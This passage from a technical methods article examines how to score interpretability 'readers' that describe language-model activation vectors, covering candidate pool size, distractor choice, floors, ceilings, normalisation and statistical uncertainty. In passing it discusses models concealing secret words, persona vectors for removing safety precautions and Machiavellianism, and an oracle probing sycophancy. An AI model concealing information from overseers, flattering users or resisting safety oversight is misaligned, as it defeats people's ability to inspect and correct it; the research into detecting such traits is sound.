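Recommender C is the best on the full catalogue but has the lowest MRR in the sample. An item ranked 100th in the catalogue has 99 of the other 9,999 items above it, and a sample of 99 contains about one of those on average. The item therefore nearly always reaches the top ten of the sample.

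The error is a bias, so repeating the test does not remove it. Krichene and Rendle found the same problem with real algorithms on a dataset of film ratings, where sampled recall and MRR would have made the worst recommender look like the best. Of the measures they examined, only the area under the ROC curve, which here equals the average p, kept the right order at every sample size. But a move from rank 101 to 100 changes the average p as much as a move from 2 to 1.

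These results apply to readers if the distractors are random and each candidate gets a score that doesn't depend on the others. Embedding search meets the second condition. A researcher can then rank the target once in the full catalogue of M concepts and calculate its chance of coming first in any smaller random pool. If the target has rank r, then M − r concepts score lower, and all N − 1 distractors must come from among them:

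P(rank 1 of N) = C(M − r, N − 1) / C(M − 1, N − 1)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Zheng, Achanta and Benjamini (2017), in *Extrapolating Expected Accuracies for Large Multi-Class Problems*, use the same counting argument for classifiers. For a catalogue of 49,637 topics it gives:

| Rank in the full catalogue | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
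| 2 | 99.98% | 99.8% | 98.0% | 79.9% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 98.2% | 83.3% | 13.2% |
| 100 | 98.2% | 82.0% | 13.3% | 0.0% |
| 1,000 | 83.3% | 13.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A pool of ten candidates barely distinguishes a target that ranks 2nd in a much larger pool from one that ranks 100th, so comparing the MAEM's 95.8% on prose concepts with the trained adapter's 82.9% on Wikipedia topics is misleading. Since 98.4% of the topics ranked in the top 100, the adapter would score at least 98.1% in random pools of ten. The two tests also differ in model, type of vector and how the winner is chosen, so the 98.1% does not show that the adapter reads vectors better.

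The published figures for untrained *SelfIE* barely constrain its accuracy in smaller pools. It put 0.9% of topics in the top 100, but the other 99.1% could have been at any rank below that. Its accuracy in random pools of ten could therefore be anywhere from about 1% to 98%. Publishing the rank of every target would let others calculate the accuracy for any pool size.

Krichene and Rendle also propose ways to correct sampled results. The simplest scales up the rank r̃ that the target has among m random distractors:

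r̂ = 1 + (M − 1)(r̃ − 1) / m

In their experiments, the correction often identified the better recommender where the uncorrected metric failed, but it also increased the variance. It cannot help when a test has only ten candidates. With nine distractors from a catalogue of 49,637, a target in first place gets an estimated rank of 1, and a target in second place gets 5,516. No estimate falls in between, so the corrected recall@1 and recall@100 would both equal the original recall@1. *Towards Reliable Item Sampling for Recommendation Evaluation* (2022) criticises another of their estimators for ignoring how the number of users affects the variance. In tests of readers, the number of vectors corresponds to the number of users, and many tests have only a few hundred vectors.

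Their main advice is to avoid sampling the candidate pool. This is easy with embedding search but harder with a judge, which has to read every candidate.

### Pools that depend on the dataset

A pool can also change size without anyone intending it. A knowledge graph stores facts as links between entities, such as "Paris, capital of, France". In link prediction, a model ranks candidate entities for the missing end of a link. Hoyt, Berrendorf and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Framework for Rank-based Evaluation Metrics for Link Prediction*, tested four models on four datasets with between 14 and about 40,000 entities. They found that MRR, one of the usual scores, tended to be lower on larger datasets. One model, TuckER, had a higher MRR on the smallest dataset than on the much larger WN18-RR, but it did better on WN18-RR after an adjustment for what random ranking would achieve.

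Large benchmarks often sample their candidates as well. Hoyt and colleagues mention one with about 80 million entities that ranks each answer among 1,001 candidates. If the other 1,000 are drawn at random, an answer that ranks 55,000th among all the entities would rank first in the sample about half the time.

In entity alignment, the task of matching entries for the same thing in two knowledge graphs, the candidates are usually the entities in the test set, so a smaller test set means a smaller pool. Berrendorf, Faerman and colleagues (2020), in *On the Ambiguity of Rank-Based Evaluation of Entity Alignment or Link Prediction*, evaluated the same trained model on test sets of different sizes. As the test set grew, the model's mean rank rose almost in proportion and its recall@1 fell. The same problem could easily occur with readers.

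Earlier papers trained on a growing share of the data and tested on the remainder, so the candidate pool shrank as the training set grew. The smaller pool accounted for part of the improvement in scores, which the papers credited to the extra training. Berrendorf and colleagues found that more training data did help the model they tested, but they could show this only with a score adjusted for pool size.

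The same mistake would occur if a researcher trained a reader on 50%, 70% and 90% of 1,000 concepts and used the remaining concepts as the pool each time. The pool would shrink from 500 to 300 to 100. If the reader had p = 0.995 throughout, its score would rise from 8% to 22% to 61% without the reader improving. Pepper and colleagues avoid this because their index contains every topic, whether or not the adapter trained on it.

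### From a small pool to a larger one

Estimating accuracy on a large pool from accuracy on a small one is much harder. Suppose a reader always ranked the target second among all 334 AxBench prose concepts. Its recall@1 on the full list would be 0%. In a pool of the target and nine random distractors, the concept ranked above the target would be present in only 9 of 333 cases, so the reader would score 97.3%. An accuracy of 95.8% with ten candidates is therefore compatible with any accuracy on the full list from 0% to nearly 96%.

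Zheng and colleagues try to predict accuracy on a larger set of classes from a smaller one. Let U be the probability that the right class outscores a random wrong class on a given input. They prove that the average accuracy with N classes is

accuracy(N) = E[U^(N−1)]

which is the average of p^(N−1) from above. In statistical terms, it is the (N − 1)th moment of U. If researchers knew the whole distribution of U, they could calculate the accuracy at any size. Zheng and colleagues measure the accuracy for every number of classes up to the size of their data, fit a flexible curve to the distribution, and use it to calculate the accuracy for more classes.

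The method was tested on three classifiers that recognise characters of Telugu, an Indian script. The table compares the predicted and true accuracy for 400 characters.

| Classifier | Predicted from 20 characters | Predicted from 100 characters | True accuracy at 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep neural network | 96.1% | 98.4% | 98.6% |
| Logistic regression | 88.2% | 72.1% | 71.1% |
| Support vector machine | 67.3% | 59.7% | 54.5% |

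Predictions from 100 characters were within about 5 points, but two of the three predictions from 20 were off by 13 and 17 points. In a face recognition test, the typical error in predictions for 1,672 people was 11 points when they were based on 100 people and 5 points when they were based on 400. An older method, which estimates U separately for each photo and raises each estimate to a power, halved these errors on faces. On Telugu characters, its predictions for the neural network were much worse, at 49.0% from 20 characters and 89.1% from 100.

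The largest increase in pool size in these experiments, including simulations, was 20-fold. Going from ten candidates to 1,000 would be a 100-fold increase, and results with ten candidates give little information about the values of U that matter most. With 1,000 candidates, a vector with U = 0.99 would almost never succeed and one with U = 0.9999 would succeed about 90% of the time, but with ten candidates both would nearly always succeed. *Predicting Classification Accuracy When Adding New Unobserved Classes* (2020) describes the same problem using a version of the ROC curve that compares the scores of right and wrong classes for each input.

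The theorem also has assumptions that some tests of readers violate:

| Assumption | Where it holds | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The candidates are a random sample from one population | Random draws from a fixed catalogue | Nearest neighbours, pairs of opposites |
| Each candidate's score is independent of the other candidates | Embedding search, log probabilities from the reader | A judge who reads the whole list, embeddings centred on the average of the pool |
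| No ties | Most embedding scores | Grades from a judge, duplicate labels |

Breaking ties at random satisfies the last assumption. None of the three Telugu classifiers satisfied the assumption of independent scores, but the predictions from 100 characters were still fairly good. A judge, however, may assess each candidate in light of the others on the list. For example, a judge that sees both "dogs" and "animals" may check whether the description is specific enough for "dogs". Its accuracy on a long list is therefore best measured directly, for example with nested pools of 10, 30 and 100 candidates for the same vectors.

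The assumption of a random sample is harder to fix. Even the population is often arbitrary, because someone had to choose which concepts to catalogue. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a hierarchy, in which broad classes split into narrower ones, may describe many label sets better than independent draws. This seems to fit concepts well. Adding 900 concepts from new fields to a pool of 100 would make identifying the target only a little harder, while splitting each of the 100 into ten subtypes would make it much harder.

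### Which distractors are in the pool

Pools of the same size can differ greatly in difficulty. When De Schamphelaere and colleagues gave their judge a single new text about an AxBench concept, it picked the right candidate out of ten 95.8% of the time for prose, 50.8% for code and 21.1% for mathematics.

Part of the reason may be how the pools were built. Each pool has the target and nine other concepts from the same genre. If those nine are drawn at random, a given close relative of the target appears in about 2.7% of prose pools (9/333), 7% of code pools (9/127) and 24% of mathematics pools (9/37). A text about one mathematical concept may also show several others, which would make the test harder even without close relatives in the pool.

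Different kinds of distractor expose different errors:

| Distractors | Error they expose | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Random | The description is unrelated to the target | Broad categories are enough to win |
| Same category | The description names only the category | Close relatives may still be rare |
| Nearest neighbours | The description fits a related concept equally well | Some neighbours may be synonyms |
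| Opposites | The description has the sign wrong | Many concepts have no clear opposite |

#### Distractors from the same category

The same-genre rule stops a reader from winning by describing only what the concepts in a genre have in common. All concepts in a genre share the same negative texts, so their vectors have a large component in common, and the median cosine similarity between two of them is 0.73. If the target were a concept about code and the nine distractors came from prose, a reader could win by describing this component as "computer code".

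A genre is still a broad category, and the outcome can depend on a single distractor. For the concept "plant viruses", the MAEM wrote about viruses spreading among plant hosts, and the judge chose correctly. Given the other readers' texts, the judge chose "scientific research and medical conditions". Without that candidate in the pool, some of those readers might have succeeded with the same texts. Averaging over several random pools for each vector would reduce the effect of any one distractor.

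#### Nearest neighbours

A harder pool consists of the concepts most similar to the target. The researcher should choose them by comparing labels, because the AxBench vectors can be similar for reasons unrelated to their concepts. The researcher should also choose them before looking at any reader's output. Using the concepts that reader A most often confused with the target would make the test unfairly hard for A compared with reader B.

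A target concept's closest neighbours are the most likely to be its synonyms. "Automobiles" would rank as an excellent distractor for "cars" by cosine similarity, but choosing it would not be an error. Someone therefore has to read the list and remove the synonyms.

#### Duplicates

Duplicate entries in a catalogue lower scores more as the pool grows, because a larger random pool is more likely to include the target's duplicate. Suppose a catalogue has 1,000 entries and each concept appears in it twice under different names. A random pool of ten would include the target's duplicate 0.9% of the time, so a perfect reader would score about 99.5%. With the whole catalogue as the pool, the same reader would score 50%, having to guess between the two names every time. The duplicates would cause this drop, though it would look like an effect of pool size.

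Link prediction has a standard way to handle questions with several correct answers. If a graph records that a person speaks French, German and Italian, and the test answer is French, the evaluation removes German and Italian from the candidates, so a model isn't penalized for ranking German above French. Applying this to descriptions of internal representations means removing every other label that would also be correct.

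Berrendorf and colleagues point out that removing the other correct answers makes the pool smaller for some targets than for others. In their smallest example, a graph with four entities, one question has three correct answers, and removing two of them leaves only two candidates. If 50 other features share the target's label, removing them would take 50 candidates out of the pool. This hardly matters in a catalogue of 50,000, but it would halve a pool of 100, so the researcher should replace the removed labels with new distractors.

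#### Opposites

The persona pools contain the target behaviour and four others drawn at random, each with its opposite. A reader whose texts always identify the behaviour but never distinguish it from its opposite would score 50% on these pools, but 100% if the distractors were nine unrelated behaviours.

The J-lens made this kind of error on the vector for removing safety precautions, for which the judge chose the opposite behaviour, endorsing oversight. The words "freedom" and "restrictions" show that the vector is about limits, but not whether it is for or against them. If the pool had contained no behaviour in favour of limits, the judge would probably have picked the target, and the error would have counted as a success. Corpus search also failed on this vector. Its top passage was about the Torah, and the judge chose a behaviour about following moral rules. A pool without opposites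 could also have revealed this error.

The AxBench pools include no deliberate opposites, so the MAEM's high accuracy on them gives little evidence about whether its texts get the sign right. Its 83.7% accuracy on persona vectors is better evidence, although the researchers also made those vectors differently.

Pairs of opposites also make the pool easier in one respect. A judge that can tell only that a text expresses a harmful attitude may be able to rule out about half of the ten candidates. It would then be right about 20% of the time by guessing among the rest, instead of 10%.

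### What a closed list hides

A judge who must choose from a list can pick the target even when the description fits it poorly, as long as the description fits the other candidates worse. For the vector about removing safety precautions, the natural language autoencoder's first text described a Wikipedia-style article on numerology and optimisation theory, with arguments about maximising human happiness and freedom. Someone who read that text without a list would be unlikely to think of an AI that wants fewer safety rules, but the judge identified the behaviour from all eight sets of the autoencoder's texts.

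The MAEM has similar cases, such as a text for Machiavellianism that describes printer cartridges as tools for getting in at any cost, whatever the law says. The judge also identified the Machiavellianism vector from all eight sets. The text expresses a relevant attitude, but the candidate list supplies a one-sentence description of the behaviour, so the judge doesn't have to work out that the text is about a persona rather than printers.

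A simple way to check how much the list helps is to ask the judge for its own answer before showing it the list. If the judge first writes "office supplies" but picks the right behaviour once it sees the candidates, its correct choice depended largely on the list. The share of vectors for which the judge's own answer matches the target shows how much a person could learn from the descriptions without knowing the candidates.

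#### When the right concept is missing

When the vector is unknown, the right concept may not be on the list. Forced choice still gives an answer, and that answer may look confident. In the earlier invented example, the candidates' probabilities total 0.20, with 0.12 for "leaf" and 0.03 for "moon", so "moon" has a 15% share. If "leaf" is not on the list, the total falls to 0.08 and the share of "moon" rises to 38%, although the oracle's probability for "moon" is still 0.03.

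The total probability of all the candidates drops from 0.20 to 0.08 here, which is a warning sign. Dividing by the total removes this information, so the total is worth recording separately. Torrielli and colleagues found that the more confident half of forced choices is right at least 90% of the time, but their 20 candidates always included the secret word. Their result therefore doesn't cover an auditor whose list lacks it.

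#### Adding "none of these"

A test can also let the judge reject every candidate. This makes the judge less likely to match a vague description to the target by elimination, since it can decide that "something technical" is too vague for "backpropagation". But if the target is always on the list, "none of these" is never the right answer, so the test cannot show whether the judge would choose it when the target is missing.

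The researcher should therefore replace the target with another distractor in some of the lists, which keeps all lists the same length. The researcher can then measure how often the judge picks the target when it is present and how often it picks "none of these" when the target is absent. A judge that always picks "none of these" gets 0% on the first measure and 100% on the second, while one that never picks it gets at most 100% on the first and 0% on the second. Averaging the two accuracies would hide whether a judge rejects too often or too rarely.

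The judge's instructions also have to define when a description is good enough to count as a match. If the target is "rose" and the description is "a flower", a strict judge would choose "none of these" and a lenient one would choose "rose". Both choices could be reasonable, but they would give different accuracies for the same reader. A few worked examples, including at least one description that is too broad, would make the rule explicit.

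## Setting floors and ceilings and reporting comparable scores

A score of 95.8% is hard to interpret without knowing what an uninformative description and an ideal one would score on the same test. The floor is the score a reader gets without information from the vector, and the ceiling is the score of the best text one could expect. Researchers have to measure both, because they can be far from the values one would assume, 1/N and 100%.

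### Floors

Suppose every test uses the same list of candidates and the answers carry no information about the target. Let π(c) be the share of vectors whose target is c, and q(c) the share of answers that pick c. Then

accuracy = Σ over c of q(c) · π(c)

If all N concepts are targets equally often, chance accuracy is 1/N, even for a reader that favours one answer. Torrielli and colleagues use the same argument for their 20 secret words. Without activations, the oracle's input is identical for every word, so it can be right at most 5% of the time. If one word were the target in 30% of the samples, an oracle that always guessed it would score 30%.

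The argument can fail when the list changes with the target. In a pool made of the target's nearest neighbours, the target may stand out as the concept most like all the others, and a judge could find it without reading anything. Showing the judge the list with a blank description tests for this. Other controls test for other explanations:

| Control | What a high score would mean |
|---|---|
| The candidate list without a description | The list gives the target away |
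| Another vector's description | The judge favours the target whatever the text |
| The reader without a vector | The reader's habits are enough to pass |
| An untrained reader with the vector | Training adds little |
| The source text alone | The test does not require reading the vector |

#### Another vector's description

De Schamphelaere and colleagues had their judge read texts that the MAEM had written for a different vector. The judge picked the target for 0.0% of the AxBench prose concepts and 4.0% of the persona vectors. It picked the concept that the texts came from in 97% of the prose tests and 86% of the persona tests, so that concept must have been on the list. The judge picked the target less often than the 10% expected from guessing because the texts described a different candidate.

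The 0.0% adds little information beyond the MAEM's 95.8% accuracy, since texts that clearly identify one concept will rarely lead a judge to choose another. A researcher can test whether the judge favours certain targets by leaving the texts' own concept off the list. In random pools, targets should then be chosen about 10% of the time on average, and the judge favours any target it chooses much more often than that.

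When a judge gives yes/no answers, the researcher can also ask it about a wrong concept and subtract the rate of yes answers for that concept. De Schamphelaere and colleagues did this for questions with an unstated link. They asked a judge whether a reader's eight texts named the link, and then whether the texts named the link from a different question. With word matching, corpus search named the link in 31.5% of cases and the J-lens in 20.7%. With the judge and subtraction, the J-lens scored higher, at 23.9% against 12.0% for corpus search.

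#### An untrained reader, and no vector

The untrained reader in the same paper is the base model with the MAEM's prompt and the inserted vector, but not its training. It scored 19.5% on the prose concepts. With 334 concepts, a guesser's score has a standard error of 1.6 points, so this result is unlikely to be luck. Inserting a vector also steers the model, so some of the concept probably appears in the text even though the model never learned to describe vectors. On the persona vectors, the untrained reader scored 13.2%, which is consistent with guessing.

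Such faint traces raise the score when the model chooses from a short list. When the same untrained model had to name unstated concepts in free text, it succeeded only about 1% of the time. The untrained model's score isn't a true floor, because the model receives the vector. The rise from 10% to 19.5% reflects what an untrained model passes on, and the further rise to 95.8% reflects what training adds.

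De Schamphelaere and colleagues measured a floor using texts written without a vector, but only for a different score, the centred cosine between the target activation and the activations that a text produces. The best of eight such texts averaged 0.175, compared with 0.191 for the best of eight from the untrained reader and 0.822 for the best of eight from the MAEM. A floor needs the same number of attempts as the reader, because the best of eight random texts scores higher than a typical one.

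A control should change one thing at a time. The difference between 0.175 and 0.191 is hard to interpret because the text without a vector came from a *Patchscopes* prompt, while the untrained reader used the MAEM's prompt. Inserting the vector while keeping the *Patchscopes* prompt fixed raised the score by 0.042 to 0.060, depending on the layer.

#### The source text alone

Bauer and colleagues describe the problem of text inversion, in which a reader can answer correctly from the recovered source text without learning what the model did with that text.

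In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested how many questions can be answered from the text alone. They compared readers with an ordinary language model that received the source text and the question but no activations. The questions asked for simple facts, such as the currency of a country named in the text. On Llama-3.1-8B, a reader trained on LatentQA and the text-only model both averaged 64%. On Ministral-8B, the text-only model averaged 68% and the reader 61%.

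They then tested whether the activations contain enough of the text for this to work. One model reconstructed the text from Llama's activations, and another answered the question from the reconstruction alone:

| Fact asked for | LatentQA reader | Answer from reconstructed text |
|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 79% | 82% |
| Country of a dish | 45% | 59% |
| Position of an athlete | 66% | 58% |
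| Sport of an athlete | 84% | 76% |
| Company behind a product | 67% | 68% |
| Constellation of a star | 41% | 42% |

The reconstruction was significantly better for dishes and significantly worse for both questions about athletes. A good score on these questions is therefore no evidence against the reader working by reconstructing text, though the result doesn't prove that it does. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) uses text inversion itself as a reader. A model trained only to reproduce the source text scored 0.411 on questions about that text, below LatentQA at 0.516. After further training that rewarded better reconstructions, the paper's inversion readers reached about 0.6.

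How much this matters depends on where the vector comes from. Each Wikipedia vector comes from a prompt that names its topic, so a reader can answer correctly by recovering the prompt. The test measures how well a reader extracts the topic, but not whether it found anything beyond the prompt. In the secret-word test, by contrast, a reader that copies the prompt gets the answer wrong. A difference-of-means vector has no single source text, so the closest equivalent is a set of texts about the concept, which De Schamphelaere and colleagues use as a ceiling.

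Bauer and colleagues suggest another control for activations from ordinary text. They take activations at identical tokens that follow different passages and check whether the reader's answers differ meaningfully. A reader that recovers only the local tokens fails this test, but one that recovers the earlier passage can still pass.

The team also trained a model on the text alone, using the same objective as an oracle. It performed about as well as the oracle, but they consider the result too uncertain to be strong evidence.

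A text-only comparison can also be unfair to the activation reader. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle why a model was about to revise its reasoning. The oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 when given a single activation and 2.10 when given the last 50. With about 20 activations, it matched a model that saw the full text. Someone who tested only a single activation would have concluded that reading the text was better.

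### Ceilings

Texts about the concept that played no part in building the vector show how well the judge and the pool work together. On prose, the MAEM's 95.8% is close to the 99.4% that such texts reach, which leaves little room for improvement. But these texts are not an upper bound. The table shows what happens when the judge sees a single text:

| Text | Prose (334) | Code (128) | Mathematics (38) |
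|---|---|---|---|
| New text about the concept | 95.8% | 50.8% | 21.1% |
| MAEM | 93.7% | 64.8% | 39.5% |
| Natural language autoencoder | 90.4% | 61.7% | 42.1% |

On mathematics, the judge identified 8 of 38 concepts from the new text and 15 from the MAEM's text. On code, the gap is 18 concepts out of 128, so the small number of mathematical concepts isn't the only cause. A reader's text can be a clearer example of the concept than a real text, because a single real text may contain several concepts from the list, while the vector is an average over 48 texts, which largely cancels out such incidental content. With eight texts, the judge can look for the common theme itself, and the new texts then did at least as well as both readers on mathematics.

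A failed ceiling is easy to miss when a paper reports only a normalised score. The usual formula is

normalised score = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

With a floor of 10%, the MAEM's score on prose with eight texts becomes (0.958 − 0.10) / (0.994 − 0.10) = 0.96. Its score on mathematics with one text becomes (0.395 − 0.10) / (0.211 − 0.10) = 2.66, or 266% of the supposed maximum. Reporting the floor, score and ceiling separately avoids producing such a ratio.

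For readers that write descriptions, a natural ceiling is the score a correct description gets. The researcher can measure this by giving the judge a paraphrase of the reference label and checking whether the judge picks the right concept. If the judge often fails, the labels are ambiguous or the pool contains duplicates, and no reader could do well.

Pepper and colleagues use a ceiling of this kind for their Wikipedia topics. They prompt the subject model to describe each topic without using its name or obvious synonyms, then score the description with the same embedding search. They call this the Taboo baseline, which is unrelated to the secret-word models. Without the ban, a model that repeated the title would nearly always succeed, because every document in the index starts with its title.

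Larger models have more knowledge of the topics and may also be better at reading vectors. This baseline helps to separate these two possible reasons for higher scores. On Qwen-2.5 models from 7B to 72B parameters, the baseline stopped rising at an intermediate size, but the trained reader's recall@100 kept growing and closed part of the gap. Pepper and colleagues also repeated the comparison on the 1,559 topics that all four models could describe well enough to rank first.

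The Taboo baseline is not a strict ceiling either, because only the reader is allowed to use the topic's name. A reader that writes "Chuuk Lagoon" has an advantage over a model that has to describe the place indirectly.

### Normalising for the size of the pool

A common way to compare tests with different numbers of candidates is to correct accuracy for guessing:

corrected accuracy = (accuracy − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N)

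The formula assumes that the judge knows the answer for some share κ of the vectors and guesses evenly among all N candidates for the rest. The judge's accuracy is then κ + (1 − κ)/N, and solving for κ gives the correction. The persona pools contain pairs of opposites, which can let a judge rule out half of the list before guessing. This violates the assumption, and the correction then subtracts too little.

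The bigger problem is that a larger pool also contains more good distractors, and the correction adjusts only for lucky guesses. Reader A from the section on pools has a 0.99 chance of ranking the target above a random distractor, but its corrected accuracy falls from 0.90 with ten candidates to 0.36 with 100.

Berrendorf and colleagues propose the adjusted mean rank index (AMRI), which compares the mean rank with its expected value under random ranking. If vector i has rank rᵢ among Nᵢ candidates, then

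AMRI = 1 − 2 · Σ(rᵢ − 1) / Σ(Nᵢ − 1)

The closed form printed in their paper omits the "1 −". A perfect reader scores 1, random ranking scores 0 on average, and a reader that always ranks the target last scores −1. The index assumes a guesser is equally likely to put the target at any position, so tied candidates must get their average rank. Under the lenient rule, a reader that gave every candidate the same grade would score 1.

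If the distractors are random draws from a fixed catalogue and all pools have the same size, the expected index is 2p̄ − 1, where p̄ is the average chance of beating one distractor. The expected index therefore doesn't depend on pool size. In Berrendorf and colleagues' entity alignment experiment, the index hardly changed as the test set grew.

The AMRI changes little among the top ranks, which matter most for identification. If a reader ranked every target 100th among 49,637 topics, its recall@1 would be 0% but its AMRI would be 0.996. A few very bad ranks lower the index more. For the trained adapter of Pepper and colleagues, the published recall figures imply an AMRI between 0.967 and 1.000, and nearly all of that range depends on where the worst 1.6% of topics ranked.

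A third approach comes from signal detection theory, which models a choice as a comparison of noisy impressions. Suppose each distractor's fit to the description is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The target's fit comes from the same distribution shifted up by D, and the judge picks the highest. The shift D is called d-prime. With φ and Φ as the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal,

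accuracy = ∫ φ(x − D) · Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

Here x is the target's fit and Φ(x)^(N−1) is the chance that all the distractors fall below it. With two candidates, D = √2 · Φ⁻¹(accuracy). Larger pools require solving for D numerically.

This calculation assumes independent candidates, equal spread for target and distractors, and no preference for particular answers. The last assumption often fails for yes/no questions. Bauer and colleagues found that an oracle asked about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) nearly always answered "No". Its accuracy was 0.50, which corresponds to a d-prime of 0 under the formula. But the gap between its scores for "Yes" and "No" separated cases where the correct answer was "Yes" from those where it was "No" with an area under the ROC curve of 0.83, equivalent to a d-prime of 1.35.

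The table shows all three normalisations for the two invented readers from the section on pools. Reader B beats every distractor on 80% of the vectors and has an even chance against each distractor on the other 20%.

| | A, N = 2 | A, N = 10 | A, N = 100 | B, N = 2 | B, N = 10 | B, N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Corrected accuracy | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
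| AMRI | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| d-prime | 3.3 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.4 |

Only the AMRI stays the same for both readers, but it ranks A above B even at 100 candidates, where B identifies more than twice as many concepts. A's d-prime falls and B's rises because neither reader fits the normal model. Real data may fit the model better. An accuracy of 82.9% among 49,637 topics corresponds to a d-prime of 5.2, from which the model predicts that 99.0% of topics rank in the top 100, while Pepper and colleagues observed 98.4%.

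Hoyt and colleagues describe corrections for other ranking scores, including the mean reciprocal rank. Each correction subtracts one constant from the score and divides by another. Both constants depend only on the test, so the corrections never change which of two readers scores higher on it. One version divides by the score's standard deviation under random ranking to produce a z-score, which Hoyt and colleagues recommend for comparing datasets.

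A z-score also grows with the number of vectors, and for recall@1 it becomes very large in large pools. The MAEM's 95.8% is 52 standard deviations above guessing, and the adapter's 82.9% is about 13,000. Both results are clearly better than guessing, but the ratio of their z-scores is almost useless for comparing the readers.

### Uncertainty

A test with many descriptions per concept has fewer independent observations than descriptions. The persona test of De Schamphelaere and colleagues has 952 sets of texts, but these come from only 119 vectors. If all 952 were independent, the 95% interval around the MAEM's 83.7% would run from about 81% to 86%. But sets from the same vector mostly succeed or fail together, so the true interval is wider.

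The researchers therefore used a bootstrap over vectors. They drew 119 vectors at random with replacement, kept all eight sets for each, computed the accuracy, and repeated this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results ran from 77.4% to 89.7%, an interval more than twice as wide.

The difference is larger for the secret words. Torrielli and colleagues report that Gemma-2-9B's oracle has an average accuracy of 21.9%, with accuracies per word ranging from 0% for "wave" and "song" to 63% for "jump". The margin of error on that average is about 1 point for these 20 words, treating the 6,000 samples as independent, and about 10 points for secret words in general, treating the 20 words as the sample.

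Concepts can also depend on each other. If several features share a label, or several activations come from one document, the researcher should resample the whole group together. In one analysis, Torrielli and colleagues resample words, prompts and questions at the same time. Their comparisons between ways of measuring confidence came out in the same order in at least 98% of these resamples, which shows that an order can be reliable even when the underlying accuracies are uncertain.

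Hard words are hard for every method, so a comparison of two readers should pair their results on each vector. The sign-flip test in De Schamphelaere and colleagues takes the difference between two readers for each concept, flips the signs at random many times, and counts how often the resulting average is at least as far from zero as the actual average. When each result is either right or wrong, only the concepts that one reader gets right and the other gets wrong affect the test.

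The MAEM identified 320 of the 334 prose concepts and the autoencoder identified 310. If they disagreed on 24 concepts, with the MAEM identifying 17 and the autoencoder the other 7, the p-value would be 0.06, matching the published value. A p-value of 0.06 doesn't show that the two readers are equally good.

Testing many pairs makes false positives more likely. Four readers form six pairs, so comparing every pair on two sets of vectors takes twelve tests. If there were no real differences and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 46%. Li and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies every p-value by the number of tests. De Schamphelaere and colleagues use Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first result that is not significant. Both methods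 give the same protection against false positives, but Holm's can detect more differences. For example, if three tests give p-values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, only the first is significant at the 0.05 level after the Bonferroni correction, while all three are with Holm's method.

None of these intervals includes the variation from the choice of distractors. If each vector has a single random pool of distractors, repeating the test with several new pools per vector shows how much the score depends on which distractors are drawn.

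### Comparing three published results

The table puts together results with 10, 20 and 49,637 candidates.

| | De Schamphelaere and colleagues | Torrielli and colleagues | Pepper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 10 | 20 | 49,637 |
| Targets | 334 prose concepts | 20 secret words | 4,964 topics |
| Subject model | Qwen3.6-27B | Four models, 8B to 27B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Distractors | Same genre | The other words | All other topics |
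| What makes the choice | A judge, from eight texts | The reader itself | Embedding search, from one text |
| Accuracy | 95.8% | 53.3% to 64.6% | 82.9% |
| Guessing | 10% | 5% | 0.002% |
| Corrected accuracy | 0.95 | 0.51 to 0.63 | 0.83 |
| d-prime | 3.5 | 1.9 to 2.3 | 5.2 |

The MAEM scores higher than the trained adapter on corrected accuracy but lower on d-prime. Neither ranking is evidence of which reader is better. Corrected accuracy doesn't account for the added difficulty of the adapter's task, which had thousands of times as many distractors. D-prime accounts for the number of distractors but treats one from the same genre as equivalent to a random encyclopedia topic. Neither measure accounts for the differences in model, vector and method of choosing. The oracles' scores are probably also low because a secret that a model conceals is harder to read than a topic named in the prompt.

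Comparisons within one column are sound when they use the same vectors, pool and method of choosing. The MAEM can be compared with the J-lens, and an oracle's forced-choice score with its free-text score. Pepper and colleagues also trained a small activation oracle on their Wikipedia data and tested it the same way. It reached a recall@1 of 81.6%, against 82.9% for the adapter, each with a standard error of 0.6 points. These scores are too close to distinguish without a paired test.

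The four oracles are harder to compare with each other because each one reads a different subject model. A lower score may mean that the oracle is worse or that the subject model hides its word better.

The MAEM and the trained adapter both score far above an untrained reader on their own tests (95.8% against 19.5% for the MAEM, and 82.9% against 0.04% for the adapter). Any finer comparison requires running both on the same model, with the same vectors and the same pool. They were built for different models, so someone would have to retrain at least one of them.

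### What to report

A paper that reports the following lets others recompute its scores and compare new readers with them:

- The full candidate pool for every vector, as a file, along with how the researchers chose the distractors and removed duplicates. "Ten candidates" is not enough to reproduce a test.
- The exact wording of every reference label, including all paraphrases and whether the score pools them. Pepper and colleagues published their topics, prompts and labels as a dataset.
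- The name and version of the embedding model and any centring or rescaling, or else the judge's name, its full prompt, the order of the candidates and the rule for ties.
- How many descriptions the reader wrote for each vector and how the researchers chose among them, with the result for a single description next to any best-of-N figure. The same applies to the layer. Torrielli and colleagues say that they picked the most accurate of three layers for three of their oracles, and on Qwen3.6-27B the layer at half depth would have given only 6%.
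- Every exclusion and when the researchers decided on it, with the score before and after. De Schamphelaere and colleagues state that they dropped one question because its target appeared in the prompt, and that they fixed their rule for removing overlaps with the training data before looking at any scores.
- The floor and the ceiling, from the same judge and pool and with the same number of texts as the reader.
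- One row per vector with the target, the description, the number of distractors that scored higher and the number that tied. Recall at any k, the mean reciprocal rank, the AMRI and paired tests all follow from these rows. If the judge returns only a choice, the row should record which candidate it chose.
- Accuracy at several pool sizes, such as 10, 100, 1,000 and the whole catalogue, with intervals from resampling concepts.
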